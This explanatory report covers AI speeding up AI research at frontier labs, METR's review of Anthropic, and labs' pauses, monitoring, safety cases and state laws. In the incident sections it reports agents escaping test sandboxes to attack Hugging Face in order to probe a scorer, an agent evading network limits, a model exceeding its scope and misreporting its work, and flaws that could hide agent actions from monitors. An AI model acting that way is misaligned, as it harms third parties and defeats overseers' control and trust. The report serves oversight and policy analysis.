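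Developers' judgments about whether they have crossed a threshold will become harder to trust as crossing one requires more demanding safeguards. Anthropic has warned that some safeguards for higher capability levels might be impossible for one company to introduce alone, which gives any company near those levels a strong reason to find that it hasn't reached them. Mowshowitz already thinks that Anthropic reached the wrong verdict in the Mythos 5.2 system card on how much AI is speeding up its own research.

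## Jumps caused by AI speeding up AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat an AI system's ability to do AI research as a danger in its own right. The research doesn't directly hurt anyone, but it could leave developers too little time to deal with other dangers. Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every six months and needs five months to test each one and build safeguards for it, which leaves a month to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research but the safety work still takes five months, a new model arrives every three months, and a safety team that handles one model at a time falls two months further behind with each model.

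AI can also speed up some of the safety work, such as writing automated tests or looking for weaknesses in a misuse filter. It helps much less with work that depends on people and laboratories. The trial of novices by Hong and colleagues took about three months of laboratory work, and a better language model would not have shortened the time the cells needed to grow.

A model also starts speeding up research before its release, as soon as the developer's own staff begin using it, so restrictions on customers do not reduce the speed-up.

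### How the feedback loop works

Better AI makes researchers more productive, which helps them build better AI. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, although some reserve the term for an AI that designs its successor without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loop using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 6%, the first elasticity is 0.6. If that 6% increase in research output then improves AI by 3%, the second elasticity is 0.5.

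The strength of the loop is the product of the two:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Each pass through this loop produces a gain 30% as large as the previous one, so the effect soon fades. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before. The table shows the gains that follow an initial 10% improvement, ignoring compounding.

| Gain in capability | Product 0.3 | Product 0.8 | Product 1.2 |
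|---|---|---|---|
| Initial improvement | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one trip around the loop | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| After two | 0.9% | 6.4% | 14.4% |
| After three | 0.3% | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| Total if the loop continues | 14% | 50% | No limit |

The middle column shows that a loop can have a large effect without sustaining itself. When the product is 0.8, the process eventually dies out, but the total improvement is five times the original one. A small rise in the product also has a much larger effect when the product is near 1 than when it is near 0.

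Several things weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Experiments need chips, so an AI that can design a hundred experiments in an hour may have to wait weeks to run them. Some steps still need a person, who becomes the bottleneck once everything else is fast. However, a better model may also earn money that pays for more computation, which could add a second feedback loop.

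A back-of-the-envelope calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, using existing data, suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI could become better at optimising research benchmarks without improving much at the wider range of tasks that people pay for. In that case, a developer's benchmark scores could rise quickly while the abilities that matter outside the company, including the dangerous ones, grew more slowly.

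### Where the developers draw the line

The three companies' frameworks define the danger in quite different ways.

| Threshold | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
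| Anthropic | Dramatically accelerate AI development, as shown by a sustained doubling of the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at about the same cost |

The second test for OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up, Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially". A company going three times as fast would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's test.

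Thresholds based on the pace of progress also give late warning, because a company can confirm a fivefold speed-up lasting several months only after those months have passed. Three such months would bring fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could confirm that the company had crossed the threshold. OpenAI tries to avoid this delay with the first half of its definition, the superhuman research scientist, which it could in principle recognise from tests.

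Full automation is also a poor early warning because research could accelerate substantially before it happens. A hundred researchers who each work twice as fast can shorten the time between models just as much as an AI that works alone. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of such early acceleration. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes in its August report.

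### Faster coding and faster research

People making claims about acceleration often confuse how fast a company writes code, how fast it does research, and how fast its models improve. A large increase in coding speed can produce a much smaller increase in how fast models improve.

The coding figures are the most dramatic. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate what this implies about research. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. With every model, he estimated that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output.

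A simple model of this type treats research output as

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

where s is the share of research that consists of coding. If s is 0.4 and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3 times as much research. But AI systems can be wordy programmers. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and the increase in research is 4^0.4, about 1.7 times. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his assumption about quality. He presents it as his own opinion, notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

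Staff estimates are higher still and even harder to interpret. Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model in October rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came from informal polls on the company's internal chat, and METR considered them very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and employees feeling 12 times as productive doesn't mean the company as a whole is working 12 times as fast.

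In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index comes closer to measuring research than a count of lines of code does, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the work Claude leads would otherwise take 26% of the researchers' hours, and Claude did all of it, the researchers could get about 1.35 times as much done in the same hours. The benefit would be smaller if Claude mainly led easy projects or ones that no one would otherwise have bothered with, and it could be larger if Claude also helped with the other 74%.

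The rise is still startling for a six-month period. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The end of that projection is the least reliable part, since the last tasks to be automated are probably the hardest for Claude.

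On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so "automated" somewhat overstates how independently the system works.

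OpenAI's High threshold concerns a system's total effect on OpenAI's researchers, which a list of tasks the system can complete does not measure. An AI intern sounds less capable than the mid-career engineer in the threshold, but OpenAI can run thousands of copies of it at once, and a researcher might prefer fifty interns working around the clock to one experienced engineer.

### From faster research to faster progress

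Even a real doubling in the speed of research wouldn't double the speed at which models improve, because some of the improvement comes from using more computation. In Anthropic's illustration of ninefold yearly growth in effective compute, computation and efficiency each grow threefold. If efficiency research goes twice as fast while computation still grows threefold, efficiency grows ninefold in a year and effective compute grows 27-fold (3 × 9), which is 1.5 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

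To double the overall pace, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold and efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which means research progressing at three times its old rate. The split between computation and efficiency is uncertain, but whatever it is, research has to speed up more than capability does, unless the company also buys chips at a faster rate.

To measure the final quantity, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different tests. In a basic version, each model has an ability θ and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a. The expected score is

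score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting θ, a and b to all the scores at once makes it possible to compare two models even if they took only some of the same tests. Anthropic then plots the ability of its leading models against time, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means that capability on the index is growing twice as fast as before.

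The result depends a lot on where the second line starts. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview came out about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months early. If the second line starts on the old trend six months before Mythos Preview, it rises 12.6 points in that time, compared with 6.8 for the old trend, so the ratio is about 1.9. If it starts three months before, the ratio is 2.7. With its real data, Anthropic got ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the starting point, according to *Section 2*.

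Most of the benchmarks in the index were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few were much use for measuring how far ahead it was. Some of the benchmarks are private, and outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers exactly.

A ratio above 2 doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. In this case, Anthropic concluded that it hadn't, after interviewing the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview and attributing the gains it could identify to human research, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos #3*. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but admitted that it was the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Early claims of large advances due to AI hadn't held up when the company looked into them. Anthropic also argued that a fourfold increase in staff productivity doesn't translate into fourfold progress.

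Anthropic also argued that the index is backward-looking. Mythos Preview's position on the chart reflects the older, weaker models that people used to build it. Any help that Mythos Preview gave researchers would appear only in its successors' scores. This was a good reason not to blame Mythos Preview for the jump, but it also meant that the index offered no reassurance about what would happen next.

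### How the estimates rose during 2026

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers in ability and on the expected trendline. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. On 1 September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's effect on research as "in line with current trends" and still rated the risk as low.

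Comparing new models with the current trend can hide an acceleration, because the trend itself may be getting steeper. The pace of progress could double while each new model still matched the trend. A fixed baseline, such as the average pace before October 2025, avoids this.

Anthropic soon began to give figures instead of general assurances. Mowshowitz reports that it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 from the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

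METR tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 before their release, and Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own each time. This agreement isn't surprising, because testers who have one finished model for a few weeks can measure how well it does research tasks but can't see how quickly the company's research is progressing.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers much deeper access so they could study how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might slow it down. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

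METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They also saw how much computation Anthropic used for training in different areas, how much code its teams wrote and what its staff said in surveys about working with AI. They interviewed about 15 important staff members and met often with the two people at Anthropic who METR thought knew most about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

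METR's main numerical estimate comes from AECI. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

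METR got a higher figure than the Haiku 5.5 card mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. These internal models make it very hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue this, and outsiders don't normally see the internal ones.

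METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause of the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain and that other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and that its fully autonomous work was still secondary, though there were signs that this work would soon matter more.

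The shift to reasoning models can also explain part of a general acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models after an initial jump. This shift explains less of METR's result, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before METR's faster period begins.

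The index may also exaggerate the change. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which reinforcement learning improves most, and Cunningham and colleagues worry about this gap between narrow and broad ability. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae notes. METR did not estimate how fast dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity are growing. If they have kept pace with the index, effective compute now grows eightfold in a six-month gap, up from threefold at Anthropic's illustrative rate.

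METR found no strong evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because new information had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a doubled pace does not by itself show that the loop has become self-sustaining. If researchers got a tool that made them twice as fast but never improved, progress would stay at twice the old pace without accelerating further. To show that the loop was self-sustaining, METR would need to see the pace keep rising, and a year of data with such a wide interval can't show this.

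Readers can't check much of the work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose how far they rested on material Anthropic had cut. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a reply quoted in full by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up progress would worsen the problem METR was investigating. But the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the most important numbers in the field, and METR's own researchers disagreed about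 how to read the evidence.

METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. That makes the result somewhat more credible, since the researchers changed their minds after seeing evidence that is not available to others.

### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research, a danger it calls Autonomy Threat Model 2. Mowshowitz accepted the card's conclusions on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment, but titled his discussion of the automated research decision "We Are Being Gaslit Here". He contrasted that decision with METR's estimate of 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had read both its report and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared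 to have been crossed already.

The disagreement depends partly on what a doubling is measured against. Compared with Anthropic's own past, the pace in METR's estimate is 1.9 times as fast, which is a doubling for any practical purpose. Compared with how fast Anthropic would be going today without AI, the increase is smaller. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace anyway, and AI has multiplied that by

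1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

On this reading, AI would have doubled the pace of research only once the overall pace reached about 2.7 times the historical rate. That is above METR's best estimate but within the range it considered plausible. Anthropic used the second comparison in August, when it wrote about how fast its research would go without AI. It could then say that it probably hadn't crossed the line, but could hardly claim to have ruled it out. The precautionary standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons would have favoured Mowshowitz's conclusion.

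Anthropic could also argue that METR's estimate concerned a different model. According to Mowshowitz's review, Mythos 5.2 is Model 3, while METR's figure reflects the stronger Model 4. Anthropic's own point that the index is backward-looking weakens this defence. Model 4 raised the measured pace because people built it quickly, using the models that already existed. If AI caused most of the past year's acceleration, most of that effect came from models older than Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is more capable, so it would presumably help at least as much.

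Anthropic makes decisions about one model at a time, but acceleration builds up across the whole company. Researchers use several models, a growing collection of agent scaffolds and far more computation than they did a year earlier. Together, these could double the pace of research even if each system card correctly described its model as a modest addition.

Anthropic deliberately limited the research skills of the released Mythos 5.2, which makes it less useful to rival developers and anyone else trying to build a stronger model. These limits do not reduce the acceleration that METR measured, because that happened inside Anthropic with versions the public never gets.

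McCandlish had replied to METR on the day of its report, before the system card and Mowshowitz's objection appeared. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also mentioned METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and its view that the pace could still accelerate. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security measures. That analysis would answer Mowshowitz only if it stated which baseline the threshold uses and how large an acceleration would cross it.

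## What developers do after a jump: restricted release, pauses and withheld models

A developer that decides a model is dangerous, or can't rule it out, can add safeguards, offer the model only to vetted customers, limit what its own staff and systems do with it, pause training, or withhold the model. Each step usually costs the company more than the one before. Safeguards and vetting mainly stop outsiders from misusing a finished product. They do little about a model that causes harm during training or testing, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

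### The Hugging Face incident

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two models broke out of their isolated environment during an OpenAI test of hacking skill, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

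OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That day it shut down the service that provided containers (isolated spaces in which programs can run) for training, because agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Restrictions on customers could not have prevented the attack, because no customer was involved. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time, and said it believed they would have stopped the attack. If so, the company already had an adequate defence but applied it to its customers' agents and not to its own tests. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

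### Stronger safeguards

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, improved how its safeguards track a user across conversations, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It also kept the classifiers that check requests and the model's internal activity. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

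As with xAI's limit of 1 in 20, repeated attempts can defeat this refusal rate. Someone who tried 20 independent jailbreaks would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. If a classifier then caught 95% of the requests that got through, the chance would be much lower:

1 − (1 − 0.085 × 0.05)^20 ≈ 8%

The 95% figure is invented, and a prompt that fools the model may well fool the classifier too. If the company also suspended the account after three attempts, the chance would fall to about 1%. Limiting attempts can therefore help more than slightly improving the classifier.

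Misuse filters don't address harm that a model causes without a malicious user, so OpenAI also trained Astra to stay within its instructions and used monitors to stop it when it didn't. To check whether Astra would repeat the July incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and placed tempting targets in the simulated security systems around them. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

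AISI, however, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra carried them out in 29% of runs and Sol in 6%. OpenAI had built its own test around a failure it already knew about, so AISI's result is probably a better guide to how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

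### Access for vetted users

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. In September, OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

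A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but it may be short. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also above the trend for cyber skills, so Anthropic's partners could not count on having much more than a few weeks before others had a comparable model.

Defenders also have to turn what they learn into software that people install. During a security exercise, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they hadn't released a new version, so users remained exposed for months, a delay that a better model would not have shortened.

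Vetting becomes less effective as a programme grows. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker take over one of its accounts. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is 39%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. Small programmes are therefore safer, but they leave out most of the hospitals, utilities and small software projects that need the help. Developers can partly offset the risk by also monitoring approved users, and they have more reason to do so as the list grows.

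### Limits inside the company

A developer's own staff and AI systems often face fewer restrictions on using new models than customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two risks of this. A company might unknowingly let a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, automate its AI research, and the model could then influence its successors. Or a small group could use a highly capable model to gain power without anyone outside the company knowing.

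OpenAI had a milder problem with a model trained to work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and started monitoring the model's whole course of action instead of single steps. It also gave users more control before restoring limited access. A small internal trial can find problems that tests miss, but it exposes the company's own systems to those problems.

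After the first Astra assessment in August, OpenAI required monitoring wherever the model used tools. Its system works in stages:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token.
2. If something looks suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble.
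4. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour even if everyone followed the procedure. OpenAI acknowledged that before July it had focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run that involved tools.

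The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in the monitors during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The review is encouraging mainly because OpenAI let outsiders look for such flaws before an agent exploited them.

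### Pausing training

Developers paused several kinds of work in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| Developer | What it paused | When | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Work resumed with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August | Projects resumed as they met the rules |
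| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic described the pause on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted under new safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | September | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |

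Anthropic also halted its external cyber evaluations. An evaluation can itself be dangerous when it gives a capable model hacking tools and a reason to use them.

OpenAI said its summer pause "did not halt all research". The company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each project separately, moving safety work to the new, more secure systems first, and some projects resumed under the stricter controls. The largest run restarted more than five weeks after OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack, and four days before the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

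A two-week pause sets a developer back fairly little. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises by about 11% in two weeks, and OpenAI had stopped only part of its work. Such a pause is useful if the company needs to fix something specific, such as a network that lets agents out, but it is far too short to solve a research problem like how to check what a model is really trying to do. Someone could also still steal the models that already exist.

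The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reported. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

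OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had closed the gap and attacked its own defences to look for others. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI also permanently stopped training the model involved. The agent had looked for a way out even though the reward signal in its training already correctly penalised this behaviour.

OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This is an improvement, but at least part of the delay in September came from people deciding whether to give the command. Monitoring that automatically pauses a run and requires staff to justify restarting it would address that delay more directly.

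### Safety cases for training

The September incident also tested one of OpenAI's safety cases, a structured safety argument of the kind engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. Business Standard quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case for the run assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

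But detection prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. Suppose isolation fails in 2% of runs and monitoring misses 10% of the escapes. If the two are independent, an escape goes undetected in 0.2% of runs. If staff also respond too slowly to 30% of the alerts, the share of runs with an uncontained escape becomes

0.02 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.7%

Slow responses nearly quadruple the risk, even with the same isolation and monitoring. Writing a safety case lets reviewers look for a missing step like this one. When an incident disproves a stated assumption, the developer also has a clear reason to stop, and OpenAI did stop.

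On 29 September, during that pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the recommendations. OpenAI recommends that developers keep records of agents' activity that no one can alter, and block further training if a model recognises tests too often. It also recommends preventing automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. The guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment.

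By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training as part of its process. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training systems. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well the model will behave. Once staff use the model for practical work, the model needs access to code, messages and the internet, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model's own good behaviour.

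### Withholding a model

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company said Astra was not the model in the 20 September incident.

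CBS News quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and preventing laziness, its tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The trade-off makes it harder to stop a model from exceeding its scope, because the persistence that makes an agent useful on a long job also makes it more likely to bypass a deliberate obstacle.

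OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it had crossed a new capability threshold. Capability still matters, because a model that ignores its limits can do far more damage if it can also break into well-protected systems. On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet the company's standards. The decision left the company without an upgrade to sell, but it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra. Withholding a model would be much more expensive for a company that had nothing comparable on sale.

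Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers and from mistakes the model would make while working for them, but the risk of misuse by staff remains, as do the containment risks that Anthropic identified in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used unreleased models. A withheld model can also speed up the company's research on its next model, as METR found at Anthropic.

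### Promises to pause

Companies decided on all these pauses at the time. Anthropic had once promised much more, pledging in 2023 not to train stronger models without the required safeguards, with no general exception for what competitors were doing.

That promise weakened in stages. By 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3, in February 2026, went further. Anthropic would delay development if it believed it had a significant lead, but would not have to if a competitor was close behind.

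Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3 of the policy, wrote that he had spent about a year pushing for the change. He thought some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

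Critics, including Mowshowitz, accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Karnofsky conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this. The critics have the stronger argument. A right to amend the policy makes the change permissible, but the pledge was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when it became hard to keep.

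Under the new rule, a company that is six months ahead can spend five months on safety and still be first. But suppose three companies are level, and each would pause if it had a lead. None of them has to pause, because none has a lead, even if all three think the next model is too dangerous. The rule therefore requires least of developers when competition is closest, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

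OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced an exception that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

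This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it depends on a rival's actual release and requires a public statement. Its weak point is the judgement about overall risk. Once attackers can use one poorly protected model, a second adds relatively little risk, so the condition becomes easier to meet as more such models are released.

OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. This promise is broader than a rule tied to thresholds, but the company decides what is unacceptable. One outside check is a safety committee of the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. The terms of OpenAI's corporate restructuring let the committee require measures against risk, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

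As of early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework, and its rules on monitoring, isolation and safety cases were spread over several blog posts. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires.

### What state laws require

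California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* noted. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly give the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm to people, but the definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

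The law doesn't tell developers when to pause. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could make its promise conditional without breaking the law. The law mainly prevents a company from quietly ignoring a rule that is still in its published policy.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how hard even this can be to enforce. In February 2026, the watchdog The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for High cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking California's AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this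 one could not.

A company that writes its own rules can benefit from their ambiguity. Even a fine for several violations would be trivial for OpenAI, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes broadly similar duties. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The shorter deadline could matter if one company's agents find an escape route that would also work elsewhere. But neither law requires a company to stop training at a particular level of capability.

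### Slowing down together

In September, Amodei proposed a way to avoid the problem of one company pausing alone. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

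Coordinating a slowdown is harder, because each company would need to be able to check that the others had slowed down too. Otherwise, companies could still use the excuse that everyone else is racing. An agreement to delay products may also violate competition law. OpenAI now supports international rules for "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Such rules could help with both problems, but they would take much longer to arrange than a voluntary pause.

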